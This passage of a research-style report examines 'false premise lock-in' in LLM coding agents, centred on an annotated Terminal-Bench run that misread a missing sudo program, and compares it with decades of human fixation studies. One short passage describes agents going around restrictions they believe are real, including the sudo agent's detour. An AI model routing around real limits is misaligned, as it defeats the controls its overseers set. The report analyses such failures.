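# False premise lock-in in language model agents, and what research on human fixation predicts

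## What a false premise lock-in is

False premise lock-in is a failure in which, early in a task, a language model agent reaches a wrong conclusion about the system it is working on, such as that the system does not allow a certain operation. A quick check would reveal the error, but the agent never makes one and spends the rest of its effort working around an obstacle that does not exist. Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people for some eighty years under the name fixation.

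An agent here is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold runs the loop, passes the commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps the history. Many engineers call this program a harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing. Usage varies enough that Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at a task, made up of steps that each contain some reasoning, one action and the result of that action. An agent's final report may differ from the state in which it left the system. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message announces a booking, but the outcome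 that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### The missing sudo program

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. One run they print shows the whole pattern in about a dozen steps. The agent was Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a lightweight scaffold called MiniSWE. Its task was to create a directory, `/srv/shared`, for a group of users, with rules for who could do what inside it.

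At step 1 the agent reasoned that creating a directory under `/srv` requires the rights of root, the administrator account on a Linux machine. It therefore put `sudo`, a program that lets an ordinary user run a command with root's rights, in front of its command. The terminal returned `sudo: not found`, which means that the machine has no program of that name. It doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. Machines where every command already runs as root often lack sudo because nobody there needs it.

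The agent took the message to mean that it had no sudo privileges. At step 2 it tried again with `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which uses sudo only for the second command. `mkdir` creates the directory, and `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded. The terminal returned `sudo: not found`, so `mkdir` must have worked, and the directory now existed in the right place. But `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent saw only the sudo error and took it as the result of the whole line. Zhao and colleagues mark the decisive error here, the step that in hindsight determined that the run would fail.

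From then on the agent worked around the limit. At step 3 it said it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared` and tried `/tmp/srv/shared` instead, again with a sudo command after the `&&`, and again it read the error as a refusal. At step 4 it said it was blocked in both places, although both directories already existed. Over steps 5 to 10 it created a third directory in its home directory, set the owner and group, and applied the access rules. Finally it ran `getfacl`, which lists such rules, and they were all in place.

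The same listing contained the evidence against the premise. It gave the path as `root/srv/shared` and the owner as `root`. The agent had written the path with a tilde, which stands for the home directory of whoever is running the commands, and here the tilde had expanded to `/root`, the administrator's home directory. An account without privileges does not have that home directory and cannot create files owned by root, so the agent had been running as root all along.

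The agent wrote good access rules but applied them to a directory that nobody had asked for. That directory was inside a home directory that ordinary users cannot normally enter, so it could not be shared with them. The `/srv/shared` directory from step 2 had existed the whole time, without the rules. Terminal-Bench passes a run only if the final state of the machine satisfies the tests, so good intermediate work earns no credit.

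### Three conditions

A run contains a false premise lock-in when three things hold:

1. The agent holds a belief about the task or the environment that is false.
2. A cheap check was available that would have shown this.
3. Later actions rest on the belief, and the agent took them without that check.

In this report, an agent's "belief" means what it states in its written reasoning and what it assumes when it acts. The word implies nothing about an inner life.

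In the sudo run, the quick check was `id`, which prints the account running the commands. Running `mkdir` without sudo was a better check because it directly tested whether the agent could create the directory. The agent did this at step 2 but lost the result by chaining a second command to the first. A check therefore helps only if the agent takes in the result, and an agent can lock in even when the answer is already in its terminal output.

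Later actions "rest on" a false belief only if the agent would probably have acted differently had it known the belief was false. A wrong remark in the reasoning does not count if it has no effect on what the agent does. An agent with a lock-in may still complete the task after taking unnecessary steps, and a benchmark that scores only outcomes will record a success without counting those steps.

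The published categories are close to this definition but don't match it. Zhao and colleagues define a false premise as acting "on an unverified assumption about the task or environment" and count it as the trigger of 30.7 percent of decisive errors, more than any other. Their definition covers a single act, even if the agent doesn't persist. They also give each decisive error only one label, and the sudo run shows how much that choice depends on judgement. The agent both misread an error message and carried on against contrary evidence, which have separate labels. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, allow several labels per run, which suits such cases better. They describe false assumptions as a persistent mismatch between what the agent believes and what the task or its observations show. In one of their examples, an agent writing database queries assumes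 every table has a column called `created_at` and keeps inventing similar column names.

In their annotation scheme, Zhao and colleagues define lock-in as the step after which they observed no recovery, whatever the cause of the error. They stress that this is an empirical label and does not mean that recovery had become impossible. Below, the term "lock-in step" refers to that step, to distinguish it from false premise lock-in, which is a pattern of behaviour.

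The false premise can also be that an action succeeded. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 tried at step 2 to move into a code repository, the command failed without any message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong directory. Wang and colleagues describe a case that is nearly the reverse of the sudo run, in which the system really does deny permission, but the agent misses the error and keeps issuing commands that depend on a change that never took place. Beliefs of this kind are easier to correct because the agent acts on them and sooner or later runs into an error, as GPT-5 did at step 23, when the terminal reported that the agent was not in a repository. An agent that falsely believes in a limit avoids the only action that would show it was wrong, so it may never encounter anything that corrects the belief.

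In either direction, the agent tends to form the belief before any visible damage. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) places the decisive step at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of 47 runs.

### What resembles it

Sometimes the limit is real. If the agent in the sudo run had been working from an ordinary account, `mkdir` would have failed under `/srv` with a permission error, and building in the home directory and telling the user so would have been a sensible fallback. Zhao and colleagues classify such failures as environment blockers. The log of such a run can look much like that of a lock-in, so distinguishing them requires checking the state of the machine.

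Lack of skill is a different problem, because no check would fix it. The agent may not know the tool it needs, or may choose a sound strategy and carry it out badly. A rough test is whether telling the agent one true fact at the right moment would have saved the run. "You are already root" would very probably have saved this one, because the agent went on to set an owner, a group and a full set of access rules without trouble, only in the wrong place. The test is less clear when the missing fact is itself technical knowledge, such as what `not found` means, and readers can't always tell from a log whether an agent lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

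A user's false statement can put an agent in the same position. For example, a user might say that a database is read-only when it isn't, leading the agent to build an elaborate export to avoid writing to it. This case may meet all three conditions, but it should be treated separately because the false belief came from a person with authority over the task. The agent has to decide how far to doubt the people it works for, whereas in a lock-in it has only its own inference to doubt.

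An agent can also know that a restriction is real and go around it anyway. This differs from false premise lock-in because the agent's belief is true but its conduct is wrong. The two can be hard to distinguish from outside, since both logs show an operation that did not go through, followed by another route to the same end. They can also overlap. At step 4 of the sudo run, the agent wrote, incorrectly, that sudo was "off-limits" and looked for another way. The detour was harmless, but it does show how an agent behaves towards limits it believes are real.

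### When a check pays

An agent that tested every assumption would never finish a task, so the definition needs a standard for when failing to check one is a mistake.

Suppose an agent believes that the direct route is closed. The workaround would take *L* steps more than the direct route, and a check costs *c* steps. Let *p* be the chance that the belief is false and that the check would show it. An agent that does not check pays *L*. An agent that checks pays *c*, and with probability 1 − *p* it has to take the workaround after all:

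cost without the check = *L*

cost with the check = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

The check is the cheaper choice on average when the lower line comes to less than the upper one, and that simplifies to

*p* × *L* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.2, *L* = 20 steps and *c* = 1 step, the left side is 4 and the right side is 1. The agent expects to spend 20 steps without the check and 17 with it, an average saving of three steps, even though four checks in five will change nothing. The break-even value of *p* is *c*/*L*, here 0.05, so the agent should check unless it is more than 95 percent sure that checking would not help.

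Weather forecasters have long used the same rule, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A user who can buy protection at cost *C* against weather that would otherwise cause a loss *L* should buy it whenever the probability of that weather exceeds *C*/*L*. The ratios Richardson collects from practice are mostly low, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. He notes that the rule assumes reliable probabilities, consequences that can be expressed as numbers, and a user who cares only about the long-run average.

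For agents, counting only steps usually understates *L*. In the sudo run, the workaround used up steps and also made the agent fail the task. If failing the task is as bad as wasting 200 steps, a one-step check is worthwhile once *p* exceeds half a percent.

The probability is the harder part. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a game in which one of three boxes held a prize. The model could look into a box, which shrank the prize by a known factor, or commit to one. If each look shrinks the prize by 5 percent, the best policy is to keep looking until one box is more than 95 percent likely to hold it, which is the one-in-twenty threshold again. The model followed the best policy in 23 percent of games when it did not know the odds and in 94 percent when the prompt stated them. Part of that gap is trivial, because no one can play such a game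 perfectly without the odds. The 94 percent is more informative, because it shows that even a small model can do the rest when given *p*, provided that it reasons before it acts. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best policy in only 20 percent of games when the prompt stated the odds and 11 percent when it did not.

The same model did badly when it had to estimate *p* itself. On a set of factual questions, its stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average, which a statistical correction reduced to about 3. In another task, the model had to load a data file of unknown format. It always ran at least one test before trying its code, whatever the penalty for testing, and training by trial and error did not change this. Here the model checked too much, the opposite of a lock-in. The set-up probably explains much of this, because Ding and colleagues presented the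 format as unknown and supplied an action for testing it. Nothing in the sudo run indicated that the agent's privileges were uncertain. An agent that treats its belief as settled in effect sets *p* to zero, and at that value no check is worth even one step.

By this standard, persistence is reasonable in a fair number of cases. If the workaround takes only three extra steps, a *p* of 0.2 does not justify a one-step check, and the agent should continue with the workaround. An agent that has already tested the limit properly gains little by repeating the test. Some checks are themselves dangerous, such as trying a deletion on a live database to find out whether the system permits it. If an explicit instruction rules something out, the agent should ask the person who gave the instruction before testing the limit.

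*Behind Human Error*, a study of how accidents happen in fields such as medicine and aviation, describes the same trade-off among people who must either act early on limited information or wait for more. Its example is the Apollo 13 flight director Glynn Lunney, who repeatedly asked his controllers whether they were sure before he let them permanently close a valve on one of the spacecraft's fuel cells. The explosion had already shut that valve, so his questions could not have saved anything, but he could not have known this, and the stakes justified the minutes he spent asking. The book warns that such choices often look like simple blunders in hindsight. The same is true of agent runs, because annotators identify the decisive error after seeing the whole run. A fair judgement depends on what the agent could have known at that step and how much work it would have taken to find out. The sudo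 run also fails by that standard, because running `id` at the start would have taken one step, and from step 2 onwards the evidence was in the agent's own output.

### Fixation, Einstellung and functional fixedness

Fixation is the general term for staying with one idea or method when a better one is available. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* summarizes the classic finding that people struggle to think of alternatives once one solution has come to mind. Einstellung, or mental set, is fixation on a method because it is familiar. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied it in chess players who had a well-known move in front of them and a better one elsewhere on the board. Functional fixedness is the failure to see a new use for an object because of its usual use, as when people who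 need a shelf for a candle overlook a box because they have seen it used as a container.

None of these quite matches what happened in the sudo run. The fixated chess player does not find the better move, whereas the agent thought of the direct route at once and then wrongly gave it up. The closest human parallel comes from Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, which Ellis and Reingold (2014) describe in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*. When the practised method stopped working, many participants declared the problem unsolvable, though people who hadn't practised that method solved it quickly.

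## Laboratory experiments on human fixation

According to Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951), two psychologists in Berlin, Zener and Karl Duncker, tried the idea behind Luchins's experiment before Luchins did, between 1925 and 1930, but never published the work. They gave people a series of problems that could all be solved by one method, followed by a problem with an obvious, simple answer. People usually overlooked the answer and applied the method they were used to. Luchins turned this into a survey of thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling, which he published in 1942.

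### Water jars

In each problem, the participant has three jars of known size, unlimited water and a target amount to measure out. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The participant fills the 127-unit jar, then pours from it once into the 21-unit jar and twice into the 3-unit jar, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. If A, B and C are the 21-, 127- and 3-unit jars, the formula is B − A − 2C.

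Participants were first given about five training problems that this formula solves. They then got two problems that Luchins called critical, which can be solved with either the formula or a shorter method, and an extinction problem, which can be solved only with the shorter method.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
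| First critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| Second critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | A − C = 25 |

Trained participants mostly kept using the long method while it still worked. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80 percent missed the shorter method on the critical problems. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77 percent of the solutions to these two problems used the long method. On the extinction problem, 64 percent of the trained participants failed, compared with 5 percent of a control group that had not been trained. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that many of the trained participants called the problem insoluble.

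Those participants held a false limit belief, a mistaken belief that something cannot be done. They had good evidence that their own formula gives 42 instead of 25. From this they concluded that nothing gives 25, much as the agent in the sudo run concluded from a missing program that it lacked permission. Trying 28 − 3 would have shown them they were wrong. The 64 percent is an upper bound on how many believed this, since some of those who failed may only have run out of time or written down a wrong answer. The parallel with the agent is also limited, because a participant who gives up on a jar problem has no alternative to pursue, so the experiment cannot produce anything like a workaround.

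The comparison with the control group probably overstates the effect a little. The controls started on the critical problems, so many of them would have used a short method twice just before they reached the extinction problem. That practice may explain some of the 59-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because people who saw only the extinction problem also solved it quickly.

Shulman raised a different objection, about the critical problems. Someone who has practised the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and stopping to look for a shorter one would probably take more time than it saves. *L* is then a few seconds at most, so under the rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, not looking is a sensible policy. The 80 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of any mistake. The extinction problem is better evidence, because the old method fails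 there and a participant who doesn't look for another won't solve it.

To get around this difficulty, Shulman wanted a task in which the long way was clearly worse. He taught ten hungry rats to run up a short path to food, then used a harness to force each of them along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he took the harness off, the rats chose the zigzag far more often than they had before, even though the short path was open and they had used it earlier. The habit evidently forms even when the detour takes extra effort.

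The water jar effect is among the more robust findings in the psychology of thinking. Bilalić and colleagues cite seven successful replications, in various formats, published between 1976 and 2004. Luchins had reported informally that extra practice made no difference to the effect, but Crooks and McNeil varied the number of training problems from none to more than 20 in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* and found that more practice made performance worse. In a 1950 paper, Luchins and Edith Luchins called most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect ineffective. Psychology Software Tools reprints the opening of that paper beside its own version of the task.

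Later work has looked at what people do while they are stuck. Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020), in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, asked one group to think aloud as they worked and another to work in silence. The fixation effect was equally large in both groups, so researchers can use spoken reports to study fixation without changing it. Such reports show people repeatedly starting with the wrong jar even while they search for an alternative, according to the research summary in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*. Eye tracking also shows that people who never switch keep their attention on the parts of the standard solution.

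*Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* reports a 2022 experiment in which 60 undergraduates at Nagoya University solved problems with five jars. It compared participants who found a shorter method with those who missed it. In one problem the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units, and the target was 14. The trained procedure gives 79 − 24 − 41, and the shorter method gives 79 − 65. Both start with the 79-unit jar, so a participant can choose the right first jar and still follow the trained procedure.

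The effect can also come from habits people formed through years of reading, without training in the laboratory. Ellis and Reingold showed people six letters, three of them grouped in the middle, and asked them to make a five-letter word from the central three and two of the others. People did better overall when the central letters were a meaningless string than when they spelled a familiar word.

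### The candle and the box

Duncker's best-known experiment concerns objects rather than methods. In the popular version, a participant is given a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table below. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Duncker's own version, as Preis describes it in a student thesis, asked for three lighted candles on a door and supplied small boxes among the materials. The main comparison is between boxes supplied empty and boxes supplied full. A full box can hold a candle just as well once emptied, but the participant has just seen it used as a container.

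Robert Adamson repeated three of Duncker's experiments in 1952 with larger groups. On the candle problem, 24 of the 28 people given empty boxes (86 percent) found the solution within the time limit, compared with 12 of the 29 given full boxes (41 percent). A gap of 44 percentage points is large for such a small change in the set-up, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the true gap could be half that.

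*Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* reports the effect among Shuar adolescents in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who grow up with few specialized manufactured tools. So it does not require growing up with many single-purpose objects. It does seem to develop with age. Six- and seven-year-olds are slower to use a box as a support after they have seen it hold things, whereas five-year-olds are not. Without the demonstration, the older children have no such trouble.

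Munoz Rubke (2018) suggests that the effect is more limited. Misleading knowledge of what an object is for caused people to get stuck on simple puzzles but played no part in harder ones. People with a better grasp of everyday physics and better motor skills were less prone to getting stuck in this way, and creativity made no difference. One possible explanation is that people fail hard puzzles for so many other reasons that the effect of misleading knowledge is hard to detect.

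Functional fixedness is less like a false premise than the failures on Luchins's extinction problem are. Participants who fail the candle experiment don't think of using the box as a support, though most would presumably agree at once that a box can hold up a candle. They have overlooked an option, so there is no false belief to correct.

*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* proposes that people plan with a simplified picture of a task because holding detail in mind takes effort, and that they keep that picture because changing it takes effort too. On this account, people overlook the box in the candle problem because of a habit that usually saves effort but occasionally makes them miss a solution.

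### Nine dots

The nine-dot problem seems to be a purer case of an imagined limit. People are shown nine dots in a three-by-three square and asked to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen. Typically fewer than 5 percent solve it within ten minutes.

In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot, runs along the top row and ends one space past the last dot. The second runs diagonally down and to the left, through two more dots, to a point one space below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column to the starting dot, and the fourth crosses the square to the bottom right dot. Two of the three turns lie outside the square of dots.

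Gestalt psychologists, who explained thinking by the way people perceive wholes, held that people trying to solve the nine-dot problem see a square and treat its edges as a boundary, though the instructions contain no such rule. If that were the whole difficulty, telling people that their lines may leave the square would be enough. Burnham and Davis (1969) and Weisberg and Alba (1981) told them this, but it worked only in combination with further hints that gave away part of the solution. Without those hints, many people still failed. Later experimenters added a visual hint to the spoken one, and performance rose only slightly. Even after people practiced drawing the shape of the solution on closely related puzzles, almost no one solved the standard problem.

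This result fits poorly with the popular moral of the nine-dot problem. Most of the difficulty remained after people learned the one fact that should have let them solve it, which suggests that the problem is largely one of skill.

Supporters of the self-imposed limit begin their answer with a more careful theory of what a limit is. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) argue that solvers get out of an impasse, the state of having no idea what to do next, by changing how they represent the problem. Solvers may relax a constraint, which means dropping an assumption about what a solution can look like, or break up a chunk, a group of elements they had been seeing as a single thing.

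Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about which problems should be harder in four matchstick experiments. Participants had to correct a false equation in Roman numerals by moving one match. An equation such as IV = III + III is easy, because moving the first match to the other side of the V gives VI, and people expect numbers to change in arithmetic. I = II + II is harder, because the solver has to move the upright match from the plus sign to the first II, giving I = III − II, and people tend to assume that the signs are fixed. To solve XI = III + III, participants have to break up a chunk, the X, so that its matches can form a V. The results fitted the predictions.

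Matchstick equations isolate one difficulty at a time, but the nine-dot problem doesn't. In their 2004 reply, Kershaw and Ohlsson argued that it combines several difficulties, which arise from how people perceive the dots, what they know and how much they have to work out in their heads. Removing one leaves the others, so it could help only a little. As a made-up example, if three obstacles each independently stop 60 percent of people, about 6 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would solve the problem. Removing one obstacle entirely would raise that only to 16 percent.

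Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne trained people on different parts of the problem and found, as this account implies, that training raised the solution rate by a statistically significant but small amount. The account also implies that the turn on blank paper is the step people find hard. In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle had tested two variants of the puzzle. Within four attempts, 88 percent of people solved a variant in which every turn falls on a dot, but only 27 percent solved one that needs a single turn elsewhere.

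The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a theory with three kinds of difficulty can explain why almost any hint fails to help much. Experiments have repeatedly shown that the puzzle is very hard and that telling people they may leave the square does not make it easy. It is still unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the imagined boundary.

### Chess masters and the familiar mate

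People who have solved only five jar problems have had little time to form a habit, and nobody is an expert at joining dots. Chess players include real experts, and a rating scale measures their skill. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above average.

Pertti Saariluoma applied Luchins's design to chess in 1990. In one experiment, six players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67 percent of the time and the better one 11 percent of the time. Six matched players saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the better solution 69 percent of the time.

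Saariluoma's players were fairly weak, and he had told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discourages reconsidering. Bilalić and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version with unlimited time. Players had to find the shortest way to win from a position that contains a smothered mate, a five-move sequence that players learn early and remember well. The position also contains a mate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with one black bishop moved to a square where it prevents the smothered mate but not the shorter one. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

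| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 6 of 6 | Not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 3 of 6 | All who saw it |
| Masters | 4 | 2 of 11 | All who saw it |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0 of 11 | All who saw it |
| Class A | 2 | Not part of the test | 5 of 8 |
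| Class B | 1 | Not part of the test | 1 of 8 |
| Class C | 0 | Not part of the test | 0 of 8 |

Every expert who missed the shorter mate could find it once the familiar one was gone, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failures. In the table, International Masters with the distraction did about as well as Class A players without it, and Masters about as well as Class B. Bilalić and colleagues put the loss at about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 percent against them.

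The figure is imprecise because the groups had only six to eleven players, and Candidate Masters matched Class C players only in that both scored zero, which would also fit a gap of two or four standard deviations. A second experiment supports the figure better. In it, 36 other experts looked for the best move in more ordinary positions. On the four harder ones, the top group found it 92 percent of the time, Masters 69 percent and Candidate Masters 35 percent. Players about three standard deviations weaker than each group, who saw the positions without the distraction, found it 91, 66 and 47 percent of the time. Every expert found the best move in a fifth, easier position, so the effect depends on how hard the alternative is to find.

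The players who failed tried about as hard as those who succeeded. In the first experiment, everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The Grand Masters found one after a median of 7 seconds. Those who never found one looked for 8 or 9 seconds before giving the smothered mate as their answer, although they could have taken an hour.

Other experts underestimated this effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They guessed 86 percent of International Masters, 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters, but the real figures were 50, 18 and 0 percent. One of the twelve asked for a harder problem, saying that no Master would miss this one.

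### Where the players looked

Players who fail to find the shorter mate say that they searched for it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) examined this search by recording the eye movements of Candidate Masters on the same two positions. As before, nobody found the shorter mate in the first position and everybody found it in the second. In the first position, players kept their eyes on the squares that matter for the smothered mate and spent little time on those that matter for the shorter one, the whole time they reported looking for alternatives. Players who saw the second position divided their attention evenly at first, then moved to the squares that matter for the shorter mate shortly before they answered.

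Bilalić and colleagues explain this by arguing that the first idea directs attention. Once a player recognizes a pattern, it determines which parts of the board seem relevant, and what the player sees there tends to confirm it. The player still feels open-minded while searching. The idea also keeps some of its influence after it stops being useful. After the bishop had moved, experts who had first been stuck on the smothered mate took an average of 78 seconds to find the shorter mate. Comparable experts who had not seen the earlier position took 37 seconds, although they knew less about the new one.

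Sheridan and Reingold repeated the eye-tracking work with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players, whom they called novices. In one position, a familiar attack in the corner was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those sixteen kept looking at the corner throughout the trial, while the nine experts who found the best move elsewhere on the board gradually looked away from it. The study replicates the main result with new positions and a task in which players only had to choose a move.

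The successful experts went back to the corner more often than the others, in short visits, apparently to work out how their new move would affect the pieces there. The total time a player spends looking at a region therefore doesn't show whether the player is stuck on it or checking a new plan against it.

The familiar attack resembled a checkmate that the defending pieces in fact prevented. Interviews afterwards showed that six of the sixteen players who chose it had not ruled out the checkmate, so they were acting on a false belief about the board. The other ten thought only that the move would improve their position, which was true, and had settled for something good enough. The gaze data look alike for both groups.

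Sheridan and Reingold then tried three positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups turned their attention elsewhere as the trial went on. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives feedback, because a player who follows the line a few moves ahead sees that it loses. A familiar move that works passably well gives no such signal. This comparison includes only one position in which the familiar move was passable, so other differences between the positions could explain part of the contrast.

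### Whether expertise helps

Psychologists have often suspected that experts are especially rigid. A few experiments seem to support this, but the evidence is disputed. In 1998 Jennifer Wiley gave people word puzzles with misleading baseball associations, and those who knew more about baseball did worse. In 1995 Hecht and Proffitt reported that bartenders and waitresses were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled repetition two years later found the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues object that this approach tests experts outside their field, as when people who know baseball are given word puzzles.

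Among chess players, those with more skill were less prone to fixation. In the second experiment, each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the best move by 1.82. Some of this advantage came from strong players who saw the best move immediately and so had no fixation to overcome, but stronger players also did better among those who missed it at first. On the three positions where some players saw the best move immediately, top players who had missed it at first later found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

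Sheridan and Reingold's study seems to contradict this, since eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move. However, the experts' average rating was 2223, close to that of the Masters and Candidate Masters whom Bilalić and colleagues had found vulnerable. Novices can also avoid a familiar idea because they don't know it well enough, and then play another poor move, so the equal numbers don't show that the two groups were equally good at finding the best move.

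A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues has had less attention than the other two, but it resembles the sudo run more closely than either. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three positions in turn. In the first, a well-known plan was correct. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, so the plan failed, and all twelve recognized this. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan correct again. Four of the five Grand Masters found the plan in the third position, but none of the other seven players did.

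Most of the players mentioned the right plan but rejected it because of a limit that no longer applied, whereas players in the other chess experiments did not see the better idea. The Grand Masters who succeeded were dissatisfied with every other plan, returned to the one they had rejected, and noticed what the knight had changed only when they examined it in detail. The players had better grounds for their belief than the agent did, since the bishop really had ruled out the plan one position earlier. With twelve players and one critical position, the result is suggestive at most and would be worth repeating on a larger scale.

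### Time and pressure

These experiments are short. The nine-dot experiments allow about ten minutes, Sheridan and Reingold allowed three, and the chess players who missed the short mate gave up on it in less than ten seconds. Participants in the jar experiments do no further work based on the belief that the extinction problem is insoluble, so they don't have hours of work to lose by abandoning it. These experiments can therefore show how a wrong idea takes hold, but we can learn little from them about how it persists for hours as more work comes to depend on it.

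These experiments also cannot supply a base rate. Experimenters choose problems because they contain a trap, and the 64 percent who failed Luchins's extinction problem had first worked through five problems that led up to it. Every problem in his series also has a solution, so anyone who concluded that one was unsolvable was wrong, whereas an engineer who concludes that a system does not allow something is often right.

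Some early experiments did vary the conditions under which people worked. Luchins found that people under time pressure clung more to the long method, and Milton Rokeach found in 1950 that the less time people had to reflect before writing down an answer, the more rigid their solutions were. Shulman also describes several stress studies from 1950, in which experimenters abused their participants, gave them unsolvable problems or told them that a personality test had revealed "strong, unconscious, neurotic tendencies".

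Frustrated participants in Richard Christie's study tried the long method on the extinction problem, where it no longer worked, more often than calmer ones did. Emory Cowen found more rigidity under a threat to self-esteem than under mild frustration, and more under mild frustration than under none. Robert Harris's results distinguish using the long method while it works from being slow to replace it once it fails, which the other studies combine. Participants under stress were no more likely than the rest to use the long method on the critical problem, where it still worked, but they took longer to find the short method on the extinction problem.

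## Fixation among operators, pilots and doctors at work

An agent on a long task is in a similar position to doctors treating a patient or operators running a nuclear reactor. The patient or reactor changes while they are thinking, partly because of what they have just done, and evidence about its condition arrives a piece at a time. Studies of skilled people at work are therefore a closer match for agents than studies of puzzles such as the water-jar problem, which stays the same however long someone looks at it.

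In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described a common failure in such settings, which they called a fixation error. *Behind Human Error* explains that people usually begin with an assessment that fits the little they know. In a fixation error, they keep to it even as the situation develops and evidence against it comes in. An episode counts as a fixation only if it lasts for some time and available cues could have made people reconsider. If they lacked the knowledge to understand those cues, the failure is classed as inexperience.

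An operator's first assessment may be correct and then go out of date. This differs slightly from the sudo run, in which the agent's premise was false from the start.

De Keyser and Woods found several patterns of behavior in fixated people. In the one they called "this and nothing else", people repeat the same action or recheck the same reading, and often notice that it isn't working but still don't change strategy. In "everything but that", they jump between many hypotheses but never consider the correct one, so they look more confused than stubborn to an observer. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away one sign of trouble after another. GPT-5 did something like this when it built a website in the wrong directory, although it had fewer warnings to explain away.

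Ignoring a warning is often correct. False alarms are frequent in many systems, and an operator who investigated every one would never form a coherent picture of what was happening. Some problems also mislead competent people because the early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer, while the later cues point more weakly to the right one. Paul Johnson and colleagues called these garden-path problems and blamed the errors on a way of reasoning that usually works but does not suit the problem at hand.

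### A pump that was off

One incident in the book, which Richard Cook and colleagues had analysed earlier, happened during heart surgery. An infusion pump was set up to give the patient sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure. When a physician opened a stopcock, a tap in the line, the drug began to flow freely into the patient.

The patient's blood pressure fell and the pump sounded an alarm, but its messages indicated that it was not delivering any drug. When the alarm sounded a second time, the physicians switched the pump off. This cut the power but left the path through the tubing open, so the drug kept flowing. The physicians believed that a pump that was off could not deliver anything, so they stopped considering it as a cause.

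They turned to treating the low blood pressure itself with drugs that raise it, then decided to give one of these as a continuous infusion. No one paid attention to the bags already on the stand until someone went to hang the new one. By then the nitroprusside bag was nearly empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

The incident meets the three conditions for a false premise lock-in. The physicians believed something false, checking the bag would have corrected the belief, and they based their search for a cause on it. But checking the bag was harder than it sounds, because an aluminium shield hid the level in the bag, the pump's own sensor covered the chamber where drops would have been visible, and several devices with tangled lines stood together. *Perspectives on Human Error* argues that accounts of individual blunders tend to hide contributing factors like these.

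The physicians' workaround was also good treatment. Low blood pressure was an immediate threat to the patient, and the drugs they chose were ideal for counteracting nitroprusside, although they didn't know it was the cause. *Behind Human Error* describes the ability to set diagnosis aside and stabilize the system as an essential skill. An agent that restores a failing service before finding out why it failed may be acting just as sensibly, as long as it remembers that the cause is still unknown.

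### Who notices in a control room

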